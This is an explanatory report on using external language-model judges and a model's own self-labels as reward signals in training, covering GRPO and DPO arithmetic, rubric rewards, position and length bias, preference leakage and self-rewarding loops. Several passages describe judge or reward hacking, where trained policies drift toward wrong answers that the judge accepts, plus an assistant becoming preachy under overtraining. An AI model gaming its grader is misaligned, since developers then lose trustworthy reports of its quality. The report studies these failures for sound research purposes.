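# External LLM judges and a model's own self-labels as training signals: cost, accuracy and reliability

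## What a training signal is and who supplies the labels

A language model acquires most of its abilities by predicting the next word across a very large body of text. Developers then train it further on its own scored answers. The model attempts a problem several times, some procedure scores the attempts, and an optimiser adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. These scores are the training signal. For arithmetic or code, they can come from a known answer or a set of tests. For many other tasks, no such check exists or having people write the answers would be expensive, so developers use a language model to score the attempts. This can be a separate model or the one being trained.

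The policy is the model being trained. A sample is one answer the policy writes to a prompt. The policy picks each token (a word or piece of a word) partly at random, so samples for the same prompt can differ. A label is a verdict on a sample, and a reward is that verdict as a number, often 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. A preference pair is two answers to the same prompt, with the better one marked. A gold label comes from a reference answer or a reliable check, such as running code against tests, and all other labels are checked against it.

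Gold labels can also be wrong. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small policies on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems, and used a program to extract each final number. Of 300 solutions that the program marked wrong but a judge model accepted, an individual check found that the program had misread 5.7%.

The source of the labels and the way the optimiser uses them are separate choices. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) divides training methods of this kind into a data source, a reward function and an algorithm, and developers can change one part while keeping the others. For example, *TTRL* (2025) treats the most common answer among the policy's samples as correct and trains on that label with the GRPO algorithm. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same kind of label with a different algorithm,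 DPO.

### How GRPO and DPO turn labels into an update

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, begins with a group of samples for one prompt. A label source gives each sample a reward. The method subtracts the group's mean reward from each sample's own reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the sample's advantage:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

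Every token in the sample gets that number as its advantage. The optimiser then makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. A clipping rule limits how far one update can go, and the original version of GRPO adds a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model. PPO, an older method, trains a second network of about the policy's size to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO uses the group mean instead, which needs no extra memory.

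Suppose the correct answer to a prompt is 15, and the policy's eight samples end in 12, 12, 12, 12, 15, 15, 9 and 7. With gold labels, the two samples ending in 15 get a reward of 1 and the other six get 0. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433.

| Final answer | Number of samples | Gold reward | Advantage of each sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 2 | 1 | 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ +1.73 |
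| 12 | 4 | 0 | −0.25 / 0.433 ≈ −0.58 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 7 | 1 | 0 | −0.58 |

The policy writes 12 twice as often as 15, and the update works against this tendency. Each correct sample has a positive advantage three times the size of each wrong sample's negative advantage. There are three times as many wrong samples, so the advantages add up to zero.

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that with right-or-wrong rewards, the update for a prompt equals the standard deviation of the rewards times the difference between the average direction that favours the correct samples and the average direction that favours the wrong ones. The standard deviation is 0.433 in the example, peaks at 0.5 when half the samples are correct, and is zero when all eight get the same reward. A policy that solves a problem a quarter of the time will produce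 eight wrong samples in about one group in ten (0.75 to the eighth power), and it learns nothing from such a group. Over the 215,608 problems of the Big-Math collection, Bay and Yearick put the share of groups with identical rewards at 44% for groups of eight. Of two popular variants, Dr. GRPO skips the division by the standard deviation, which would leave advantages of +0.75 and −0.25 in the example, and DAPO discards groups with identical rewards and samples more.

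This arithmetic doesn't depend on where the rewards come from. If a label source had marked the four 12s as correct, GRPO would have used the same formula to train the model towards answering 12.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, works on preference pairs. The policy writes two answers to a prompt, a labeller marks one as better, and the optimiser minimises

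loss = −log σ( β × [ log π(w)/π_ref(w) − log π(l)/π_ref(l) ] )

where w is the preferred answer, l the rejected one, π the probability that the policy gives an answer, π_ref the probability under a frozen reference model (usually the policy as it was before training), σ the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β a constant that controls how closely the policy stays to the reference. The bracket measures how much more the policy has come to favour w over l than the reference did. Lowering the loss raises the probability of w and lowers that of l.

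The update also carries a weight, which shrinks as training moves the policy toward the label. At the start, the policy equals its reference, so the bracket is zero and the weight is σ(0) = 0.5. If training then doubles the probability of w and halves that of l, the bracket is about 1.39 and, with β = 0.1, the weight falls to about 0.47. An early pair that the policy still orders wrongly gets a weight above 0.5. Rafailov and colleagues report that the model can degenerate without this weighting.

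The label affects the formula only by determining which answer is w. Swapping the two answers reverses the update. The eight-sample example has twelve possible pairs of one correct and one wrong sample, and a labeller with gold labels would prefer the correct answer, 15, in each.

Rafailov and colleagues used human preferences over a set of answer pairs that stayed fixed during training. Later work often replaces both the human labels and the fixed set. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), a single model writes the answers, grades them, trains by DPO to prefer accepted answers over rejected ones, and then repeats the round with fresh samples. GRPO draws fresh samples at every step. With fresh sampling, a label source that did well on the initial answers must also label answers that training has already shaped.

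### Where the labels come from

An external judge is a separate language model that scores or compares the policy's answers. In Wang's experiments, the judge receives the problem and the proposed solution and outputs yes or no for whether the final answer is correct. This judge is reference-free, meaning it has no correct answer to compare with.

Every other source is a self-label, which the policy itself produces. In self-judging, developers prompt the policy to grade its own answers as they would prompt an external judge, which is how Zhou's loop works. Majority voting needs no grading prompt, because a program extracts the final answer from each sample and treats the most frequent one as correct. In the example above, that answer is 12, so the label would be wrong. Voting also works only when a program can extract and match the answers. A certainty reward is computed from the probabilities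 the policy assigned to candidate tokens while writing, and it is higher when those probabilities are concentrated on a few candidates. It can be computed for any text, including an essay, but it measures the policy's confidence, which can be high even when the answer is wrong.

In *JURY-RL*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026) also distinguish mainly between signals internal to the model and signals from an external judge. They argue that an external judge reduces the risk that a model confirms its own mistakes, but makes the result depend on the wording of the judge's prompt, raises computing costs, and passes the judge's biases into the policy. Their own method combines internal and external signals. A majority vote proposes an answer, and the proof checker Lean decides whether that answer earns a reward.

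Other arrangements also fall near the border between external judging and self-judging. *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (Ye, Yue and colleagues, 2025) compared two graders for training Qwen3-32B on medical questions. In the baseline, a static copy of Qwen3-32B graded the answers; in the alternative, the policy graded its own answers as it changed. The static copy is better described as a self-judge than an external one because it starts with exactly the policy's blind spots, even though training never changes it. The source of the grading criteria also complicates the classification. The grader applied rubrics, lists of weighted criteria for each question, which came with physicians' annotations. Human expertise therefore shaped what counted as a good answer, while the policy decided whether a given answer met each criterion. This is still self-judging,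 but with much more outside help than if the policy were simply asked to grade.

A judge from the policy's own model family is external by definition, but its independence varies. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) had models from four families compare one another's answers in 9,312 judgments, with no model grading its own text. Each family's answers received between 3.4 and 8.4 percentage points more support from the judge of the same family than from the other judges. Same-family text was also about twice as predictable to the judges per token, and accounting for that predictability cut the measured family effect by 61%. Such a judge may therefore be partly rewarding familiarity, which is uncomfortably similar to a certainty reward. The study used a fixed evaluation panel, so it does not show how much the preference would grow or shrink under training.

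*Preference Leakage* (2025) measures how much a judge favours models trained on data generated by the judge itself or a related model. The average bias score was 23.6% when the judge and data generator were the same model, 8.9% when they belonged to the same series, and 2.8% when they shared a family name but belonged to different series.

The word "external" causes some confusion. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) classes majority voting and certainty as "intrinsic" rewards but self-verification as "external", on the grounds that checking an answer is different from measuring confidence in it and often much easier than finding it. In the paper's test case, the policy must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target, which is hard to do but simple to check. The argument is strong when a calculator, compiler or proof checker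 does the checking, since none of these gets worse as the policy changes. In the experiment, however, the policy checked its own answers in response to a verification prompt. Its verdicts can go wrong together with its answers, so this report counts self-verification as self-judging.

### Cost, accuracy and reliability

Labels can require money, computing time and human labelling, and reducing one does not necessarily reduce the others. Ye and colleagues paid no outside grader in their baseline run, but each update required roughly 1,400 verdicts (32 prompts, four samples each, about eleven criteria per sample), and grading took 70–80% of the time per step. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports spending about $2.43 once on GPT-4o labels to train a small judge, which then needed 2.33 hours of judging time in a run where a larger, text-writing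 judge needed 24.98.

Accuracy is agreement with gold labels, but a single percentage describes it badly. A judge that rejected all eight samples in the example would agree with the gold labels on six of them and teach the policy nothing. Two other measures are more useful. To see how they work, suppose a judge scores the eight full solutions as follows: 0.9 and 0.6 for the two that end in 15; 0.8, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 for the four that end in 12; 0.2 for the one that ends in 9; and 0.1 for the one that ends in 7.

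The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that the label source accepts. With a pass mark of 0.55, the judge accepts both correct samples and one of the six wrong ones, so the rate is 1/6, or about 17%. Under GRPO, that wrong sample, a fluent answer of 12, would get the same positive advantage as the two correct samples, about +1.29. With a pass mark of 0.45, the judge also accepts a second answer of 12, which doubles the rate to 33%.

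The judge's AUC is the chance that it scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one, regardless of the pass mark. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin flip, and 1.0 is perfect ordering. Here the samples form twelve pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. The judge orders eleven of them properly and fails on one, where it gives the correct answer 0.6 and the wrong one 0.8, so its AUC is 11/12, or about 0.92. DPO could train on these same twelve pairs, and if the judge labels each pair by comparing scores, the AUC is the share it labels correctly.

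What a false-positive rate does to training depends on how often the policy is wrong. Zhou writes the share of answers that a judge accepts as

accepted = accuracy × (share of correct answers accepted) + (1 − accuracy) × (false-positive rate)

In the case Zhou studies most closely, the four-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B answered GSM8K questions in a format that suppressed written reasoning, and got 20.9% right. As its own judge, it accepted 96.4% of the correct answers and 65.1% of the wrong ones. It therefore accepted 71.6% of all answers, and only about 28% of those were correct. If the policy had been right 80% of the time and the two acceptance rates had stayed the same, about 86% of the accepted answers would have been correct. A judge's accuracy on one policy's answers is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on another's.

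Agreement with gold labels measures only part of label quality. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) measures a judge's accuracy separately from its usefulness in training. It assesses usefulness by counting how often the judge fails to separate two answers in a group and how often a whole group yields no signal. Gold labels are also less definite on open-ended tasks. HealthBench, the medical benchmark that Ye and colleagues used, scores graders by their agreement with physicians, and even the best grader tested, GPT-4.1, reached 0.709 out of 1.

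A training signal is reliable if its labels stay accurate during training. Wang tested this by setting each judge's pass mark before training so that it accepted 80% of correct answers, then tracking its false-positive rate. When a 3B Qwen2.5 judge graded a 0.5B policy from the same family, the rate rose from 0.27 before training to 0.86 in steps 101 to 150. An 8B Llama judge started with almost the same AUC on that policy (0.842 against 0.844), and its false-positive rate ended at 0.76. The judges' parameters stayed fixed, but the policy's answers moved towards the kinds of mistakes that the judges would have accepted from the start. With self-labels, the labeller can change too, because each update to the policy also alters the votes, the token probabilities and, unless developers freeze a copy of the model to do the grading, the grades.

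Researchers can't detect any of this from a rising reward, because the reward comes from the label source they are trying to check. They need a test grader, meaning a model or check that evaluates the trained policy but is never used to reward it. The choice of test grader can change the result substantially. Ye and colleagues found that, before any training, Qwen3-32B scored 0.288 on the hard part of HealthBench when it graded its own answers and 0.147 when GPT-4.1 graded them.

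## How an external judge turns answers into rewards

An external judge outputs text, but the optimiser needs a number for every sample. Zheng and colleagues introduced the language model as a judge in 2023, together with MT-Bench, a set of conversational test questions, and used the judge to compare finished models. The 2024 dataset UltraFeedback applied the idea to training, with AI feedback on a fixed set of answers from many different models. In GRPO training, the judge must distinguish between several answers that one policy has just written to the same prompt, and these are often close in quality.

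### Scores and comparisons

In the pointwise format, the judge receives a prompt and one answer and returns a score. *RLLM*, by Whitehouse, Saha and colleagues, has the judge write out its reasoning before it gives the score. A program then extracts the score, and the optimiser does not receive the reasoning.

If the scale runs from 1 to 5, many samples end up with the same whole number. The judge's token probabilities are more informative. Just before it writes the score, the judge gives each possible score s a probability p(s), and a program can average over them:

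expected score = Σ s × p(s)

Expected scores can separate two answers that the judge would both give a written score of 4. Suppose the judge assigns the scores 3, 4 and 5 probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 for the first answer, and 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1 for the second. The first answer's expected score is 0.3 + 2.4 + 1.5 = 4.2, and the second's is 1.2 + 2.0 + 0.5 = 3.7. Calculating them requires the judge's probabilities, which some commercial models do not provide.

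In the pairwise format, the judge receives two answers at once. Under a typical prompt, which *TrustJudge* (2025) reproduces, the judge writes a short explanation and then the letter A, B or C, where C means a tie. The prompt also includes an instruction to ignore the order and length of the answers. DPO can use this verdict directly as its label. GRPO needs one number per sample, so Whitehouse and colleagues have the judge score both answers in a pair from 0 to 10, once in each order. They then average each sample's scores over all its comparisons.

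Comparing every pair of eight samples in both orders takes 56 calls to the judge for 28 pairs, against eight calls in the pointwise format. Picking one sample at random and comparing it with the other seven in both orders takes only 14 calls. On open-ended instructions, Whitehouse and colleagues found that more judgments per sample raised the policy's win rate on hard prompts. In the other categories, the gains mostly levelled off at pairwise comparison, and having the judge score longer lists of answers together added little.

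Developers can add a reference answer to any of these formats. The judge then checks whether an answer agrees with the reference, which is usually easier than working out the correct answer.

### Rubric rewards

A rubric divides the verdict into smaller questions. In the standard set-up that *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* describes, the judge receives the conversation and a single criterion, writes an explanation, and marks the criterion true or false. If a criterion has several parts, the answer must satisfy all of them. Some criteria describe bad behaviour and have negative weights, and for these "true" means that the bad behaviour occurred. A program combines the marks into a normalised reward:

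r = Σ (w_k × m_k) / Σ max(w_k, 0)

Here w_k is the weight of criterion k, and m_k is 1 if the judge marked it true and 0 otherwise. The denominator adds up only the positive weights, so an answer that meets every criterion with a positive weight and none with a negative weight gets a reward of 1.

A question about a persistent headache might have four criteria: the answer names likely causes (weight 5), lists warning signs that need urgent care (3), asks about current medication (2), and recommends a dose of a prescription drug (−4). The positive weights add up to 10.

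| Answer | Criteria marked true | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | likely causes | 5/10 = 0.5 |
| B | warning signs, medication | (3 + 2)/10 = 0.5 |
| C | all four | (5 + 3 + 2 − 4)/10 = 0.6 |
| D | prescription dose only | −4/10 = −0.4 |

Answer C gets the highest reward even though it recommends a prescription dose, because with these weights its good content counts for more than that mistake. Answers A and B get the same reward despite having nothing in common.

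### Tied rewards

GRPO can't learn which of two tied samples is better. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, published in September 2026, measures ties in two ways. The tie rate is the share of sample pairs in a group that have identical rewards, averaged over groups. The uniformity rate is the share of groups in which every sample has the same reward.

The paper's worked case is a group of eight samples with six rewards of 0.8, one of 0.6 and one of 0. The six equal rewards produce 15 ties among the group's 28 pairs, a tie rate of 53.6%. GRPO can still use the group because the rewards aren't all the same. Their mean is 0.675 and their standard deviation about 0.263, so each of the six top samples gets an advantage of +0.47, the sample with 0.6 gets −0.28, and the sample with 0 gets −2.56. The update mostly moves the policy away from the one very bad answer and doesn't distinguish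 among the six good ones.

The study tested how the format of the verdict affects training. It used GRPO to train two small policies, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B, on medical or scientific questions, with either Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct or GPT-OSS-20B judging the samples. The larger GPT-OSS-120B then graded the trained policies on two test sets per field. Each format therefore has sixteen test scores, two for each of the eight combinations of policy, judge and field.

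The first experiment replaced the true-or-false mark for each criterion with a rating from 0 to 10. Ratings lowered the tie rate in all eight combinations. They led to a higher test score in 10 of 16 comparisons, seven of eight with GPT-OSS-20B as the judge but only three of eight with the 3B judge. With GPT-OSS-20B, four of the seven gains were below 0.01, and the largest was on ResearchQA, a set of scholarly questions, where Qwen3-1.7B rose from 0.557 to 0.589.

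Yet GPT-OSS-20B was less accurate with ratings than with true-or-false marks in all four of its combinations. This suggests that a judge can become less accurate and still train a better policy, although the two accuracy figures are not fully comparable. The study took its gold labels from three stronger models. It scored true-or-false marks by whether they matched the majority of those labels, and ratings by their distance from the average.

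*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* attributes the better training results partly to the finer rewards. Its other experiments support this only in part. One had the judge give verdicts without explanations, and another had it mark all the criteria in a single call. Two cases with Qwen3-1.7B as the policy show how loosely ties and test scores are connected:

| Judge and field | Format | Tie rate | Uniform groups | Outside test set | Held-out test set |
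|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medicine | explanation, then verdict | 34.8% | 6.2% | 0.261 | 0.321 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medicine | verdict only | 69.4% | 38.8% | 0.262 | 0.323 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, science | one criterion per call | 26.3% | 2.6% | 0.558 | 0.516 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, science | all criteria in one call | 63.6% | 33.8% | 0.547 | 0.494 |

In the medical case, the tie rate doubled and neither test score fell. In the science case, it more than doubled and both scores fell, but by only 0.011 and 0.022. Ties may not explain that drop, since judging all the criteria at once also made the 3B judge mark more of them as met, especially in the early and middle parts of the rubric. The tie rates are rough because they come from the first 80 steps of one run per setting. Many ties may have done so little damage because a tie only removes information, while a mistaken difference in reward pushes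 the policy in the wrong direction.

The order of explanation and verdict had a more consistent effect. In 12 of 16 settings, policies had the highest average score when the judge gave its verdict before its explanation. The study suggests that a weak judge can write a mistaken explanation and then follow it to the wrong verdict. Explanations are often poor even when the verdict is right. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared judges' explanations with human critiques of the same answers. The explanation was flawed for 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts and 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. Gemini 2.5 Pro made these comparisons, including those for its own explanations, so the rates depend on how it interpreted the critiques. A sensible-looking explanation or a correct verdict is therefore weak evidence that a judge has good reasons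 for its verdicts.

### Reading the verdict from inside the judge

Researchers can also get a verdict from the judge's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer of a language model produces as it processes its input. Only the last layer's activations determine the word the judge writes. A probe is a small classifier that predicts the better answer from the activations. Researchers train it on comparisons that people have labelled, without changing the judge.

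In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) run the judge on each pair of answers in both orders, record the activations at the point where the verdict would appear, and average them over the two orders. They then apply the judge's output layer to the activations at every depth to get a provisional verdict for each layer. A logistic regression learns how much weight to give each verdict.

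Mukherjee and Sitaram tested 50 judges on the adversarial part of LLMBar, a benchmark in which the worse answer looks better on the surface. Averaged over both orders of the answers, the judges' verdicts agreed with the human label 45.6% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The probe reached 75.8%, and a larger probe with access to the full activations reached 84.6%. Always choosing the shorter answer would have scored 79.9% on this set, so a probe could do well by learning little more than length. Mukherjee and Sitaram therefore removed the influence of length and eight other surface features. The larger probe still reached 68.6%, against 50.7% with shuffled labels, so the activations contained information about quality that the verdicts did not reflect.

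If human labels are available, they can be used to retrain the judge or to train a probe on the frozen judge. Mukherjee and Sitaram compared a 41-parameter probe with a full fine-tune of Mistral-Small-24B, which changed 23.6 billion parameters. They trained both on the same 3,349 labels and tested them on 590 other items. Accuracy was 0.753 with the probe, 0.700 for the unchanged judge and 0.659 for the fine-tuned judge.

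The comparison puts fine-tuning at a disadvantage because it used a standard recipe without adjusting the settings. Accuracy fell mainly on one safety dataset, from 0.716 to 0.569. Without that dataset, fine-tuning improved the judge from 0.690 to 0.715, though the probe still scored higher, at 0.781. In a separate test, LoRA, a lighter method that trains a small set of added parameters, beat the probe by 0.724 to 0.634. The result supports probing over one untuned recipe, and Mukherjee and Sitaram claim no more than that.

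They also tested the probe as a source of training labels by labelling the same answer pairs with the judge's verdicts, the probe and human labels. They trained a small policy with DPO on each set of labels and measured its accuracy on held-out pairs with human labels. On adversarial LLMBar, a 1.5B policy reached 0.463 with verdict labels, 0.787 with probe labels and 0.825 with human labels. Using the probe closed about 90% of the accuracy gap between verdict labels and human labels, although the test had only 80 items. On RewardBench 2, where the same judge's verdicts were already good, the accuracies were 0.906, 0.931 and 0.960. These accuracies measure how well a policy ranks answers, so neither result establishes that the policy writes better ones.

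The probe helps most where judges are easy to mislead. Across eight benchmarks, its advantage tended to be larger where answer length alone was a better predictor of the human label (rank correlation 0.90). It had no reliable advantage on two rubric tasks, where the judge scores one answer at a time. Reading a judge's activations therefore looks more useful for labelling DPO pairs than for computing rubric rewards, and it always requires some human labels from the same task.

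### Position and length bias

According to *DIAL* (2026), Zheng and colleagues found in 2023 that LLM judges have position bias and favor long answers and their own text. Newer judges still have position bias. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) showed 1,200 pairs of summaries to each of four judges in both orders. When the judges had to choose a winner, swapping the order reversed the verdict for 24% of pairs with GPT-OSS-120B and 53% with DeepSeek-V3.1. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which covers advertising in model answers, reports a mean swap error of 31.4% across eight judges and 24.4% for the best one. The bias can be worse with longer texts. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), GPT-5.2 gave inconsistent verdicts after a swap on 55.6% of pairs in one dataset.

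The direction of the bias also varies. Early studies mostly found a preference for the first answer. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 908 verdicts on a set of summaries that depended on the order of the answers, and 794 of them favoured the second answer. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave only 142 such verdicts and leaned much less to one side. Developers have to measure the bias for each judge rather than apply one standard correction.

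The usual remedy, which also goes back to Zheng and colleagues, is to judge every pair in both orders and count contradictory verdicts as a tie. This removes the bias, but at a flip rate of 53%, more than half of the pairs would have no winner. Position bias is likely to be strong in policy training, because samples from one policy are often close in quality, and *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that the bias is strongest for such pairs.

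Averaging over both answer orders does not reduce length bias and can even expose it. On adversarial LLMBar, it lowered the judges' accuracy from 48.3% to 45.6%, because position bias had been hiding part of their preference for longer answers. Mukherjee and Sitaram traced both biases to particular parts of the network. Switching off a few attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, reduced position bias by 33–54%, compared with about 3% for random heads. They also removed the length bias by deleting one set of directions from the activations, but the judges then agreed with people no more often than before.

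### Questions the judge cannot answer

A judge's own knowledge limits its accuracy more strictly. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, had finance professionals write 160 questions with reference answers and added 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200 questions, and human annotators marked the 1,200 answers correct or incorrect. Five of the models then judged pairs of answers, one correct and one incorrect. The study separated the questions each judge had answered correctly from those it had got wrong.

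The table gives the agreement with the human annotators as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Judge | Could answer: no reference | Could answer: human reference | Could not answer: no reference | Could not answer: own answer as reference | Could not answer: human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
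| Phi 4 | 0.67 | 0.91 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

Every judge was much worse at grading questions it could not answer itself. Those questions may also be harder to grade for other reasons, but giving the judge a human-written reference answer restored most of the agreement, which suggests that the judges mainly lacked the correct answer. Having a judge write its own reference first did not help and usually made grading worse, because the judge then compared each answer with its own mistake.

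The reference has to be correct, but a person doesn't have to write it. GPT-4o's answers worked nearly as well as human ones once people had confirmed that they were right. Unchecked references are risky. Krumdick and colleagues found a wrong answer or invalid reasoning in 15 of the 40 GPT-4-written references that MT-Bench supplied for these questions.

The judges in this study date from 2024, and current models can answer many more questions, but the same dependence appears in later training work. Whitehouse and colleagues trained judges to mark a 1.7B policy's maths solutions without references. Training raised a 32B judge's accuracy from 70% to 81% but left a 1.7B judge's at 57%. Providing a reference raised the untrained 32B judge's accuracy by 16 points, and combining a reference with training raised it to 92%.

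References don't help every judge on every task. In *AgentJudgeBench*, which tests judges on how well models use software tools, giving judges the correct answer as a reference lowered agreement by 1.5 points for GPT-5.4 and by 3.9 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A likely reason is that the judges followed the reference too closely and rejected other valid solutions. References are most useful where a question has one correct answer. Without a reference, a judge is least reliable on questions beyond its own ability, which are often the ones developers most want a policy to learn to answer.

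### Judges related to the training data

Preference leakage is a judge's bias toward another model that has picked up some of the judge's style. It can arise when developers train a policy on a stronger model's answers and later use that model, or a closely related one, as the judge. It differs from self-preference, which is a judge's bias toward its own answers.

To measure the effect, *Preference Leakage* had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B answer the same 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts. It trained a separate copy of a student model on each set of answers, then had the three original models judge the students against one another. The bias score is how far a judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average win rate that the two judges in a pair give that student. The 23.6% given earlier comes from one pair, GPT-4o and Gemini, with Mistral-7B as the student. GPT-4o and Llama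 showed no such bias, with a score of −0.1%.

The 23.6% score came from students that had imitated complete answers. The score fell to 5.2% when GPT-4o and Gemini only labelled preference pairs for DPO and other models wrote the answers. Preference labels therefore seem to pass on much less of a judge's preferences than full answers do, at least in one round of training on fixed pairs.

The judges do not seem to recognise their students, since they did about as well as guessing when asked to identify them. A small classifier trained for the task told the three students apart with 82% accuracy. Much of the difference between the students' answers is in style and format. For GPT-4o and Gemini, having another model rewrite the answers in a neutral style cut the bias score from 17.5% to 9.0%. In a test on human-labelled comparisons, changing the judge's prompt did not reduce the bias, but a correction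 fitted on a separate set of examples cut it by more than half.

GRPO should cancel some of this bias, because it subtracts the group's mean reward from each sample's reward. If the judge gives every sample in a group the same bonus for a familiar style, the bonus disappears. Samples closest to the judge's style keep any extra credit they get, and training would then push the policy further toward that style. The bonus does not cancel when a related model is the test grader, because that grader compares policies that may have learned from different models.

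## How a model judges its own answers

A policy can also judge its own answers. In the basic self-rewarding loop, the policy writes several answers to a prompt and is then prompted to grade each one. A program pairs the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one and marks the first as preferred. DPO trains the policy on many such pairs, and the updated policy writes and grades the next batch of answers.

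Suppose four answers get average scores of 4.3, 4.0, 3.7 and 3.3 out of 5. The program keeps only the answers that scored 4.3 and 3.3. If all four had scored 4.0, it would discard the prompt.

### From Constitutional AI to self-rewarding models

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), an early example of this from Anthropic, replaced human labels for harmfulness with a model's judgments, guided by 16 written principles. In the first stage, a model trained only to be helpful answered prompts designed to draw out harmful content. It then criticised and rewrote each answer four times, using a randomly chosen principle each time. Bai and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers.

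In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each prompt, and a feedback model answered a multiple-choice question about which was less harmful. The probabilities it gave the two options became the label. A separate preference model was trained on 182,831 of these comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, and its scores were the reward for reinforcement learning. The feedback model was usually the same kind of pretrained model that the policy had started from, so this setup is closer to a frozen self-judge than to the full loop.

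Crowdworkers rated the resulting assistant as less harmful than one trained on human harmfulness labels. With too much training, it became preachy and told users that they were "valid, valued, and cared for" in response to most hostile prompts. Labels expressed as probabilities worked much better than all-or-nothing labels. When the feedback model reasoned before choosing, its probabilities moved close to 0% or 100%, and Bai and colleagues got better behaviour by restricting them to between 40% and 60%.

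In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 70B using its own grades of its own answers. They first fine-tuned the base model on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading to produce M1. For each new prompt, M1 wrote four answers and graded each one three times on a five-point scale. DPO on pairs of higher- and lower-graded answers produced M2, and repeating the process with M2 produced M3. For testing, GPT-4 compared each model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo.

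| Model | New training data | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | Agreement with human rankings when judging | Average answer length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | human-written answers, grading examples | 9.94% | 78.7% | 1,092 |
| M2 | 3,964 self-labelled pairs | 15.38% | 80.4% | 1,552 |
| M3 | 6,942 self-labelled pairs | 20.44% | 81.7% | 2,552 |

A fourth round raised the win rate to 22.97%, a gain about half as large as in each earlier round. Answer length more than doubled between M1 and M3, and LLM judges tend to favour long answers, so the win rates probably overstate the improvement. Human graders also preferred the later models in a blind comparison on 50 prompts, but the graders were the researchers themselves.

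The model's judging skill came mostly from human data. A version trained without the grading examples agreed with human rankings on 65.1% of pairs. Adding the examples, which Yuan and colleagues had filtered for agreement with human rankings, raised this by 13.6 points, and two rounds of self-labelling raised it by another 3.0. Mathematics benefited least from self-labelling, and accuracy on GSM8K fell from 60.3% before it (M1) to 57.7% after two rounds (M3).

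Yuan and colleagues worked at Meta and New York University. Later versions of the method also come from companies that develop their own models, including Alibaba and Baidu. These papers report experiments on research models, mostly built on the openly available Llama and Qwen families. They show that the companies study self-judging, but a developer's account of how it trained a released product would be stronger evidence that the method is used in such products.

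### Frozen and live judges

In Yuan and colleagues' loop, the judge changes between rounds but stays fixed while it labels a batch. Developers can also freeze the judge throughout training. DPO already needs a frozen reference copy of the model in memory, and Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) use that copy as the judge in *Aligning Large Language Models by On-Policy Self-Judgment*. They first train one model on human preference data to write answers and to pick the better of two. They then train one copy of it as the policy and keep another frozen as the judge. The policy writes two new answers, the judge compares them in both orders, and DPO updates the policy.

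Training with a self-judge takes the memory of two models, while conventional reinforcement learning with a separate reward model took three in the same study. Starting from Llama 2 7B, the self-judged policy won 44.9% of comparisons on the AlpacaEval benchmark, against 33.5% for the conventional method. Better labels are unlikely to explain the difference, because the self-judge agreed with human preferences on 67.8% of test pairs and the separate reward model on 66.1%. Labelling answers generated during training probably mattered more, since the policy won only 34.3% when the same kind of judge labelled answers collected before training.

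A frozen judge can neither degrade nor improve during training. *SERL* (Ou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) trains the judge alongside the policy, so it changes with every update. For each prompt, the model writes four answers, which form six pairs. It judges each pair four times, twice in each order, for a total of 24 verdicts. An answer's reward is its share of the wins.

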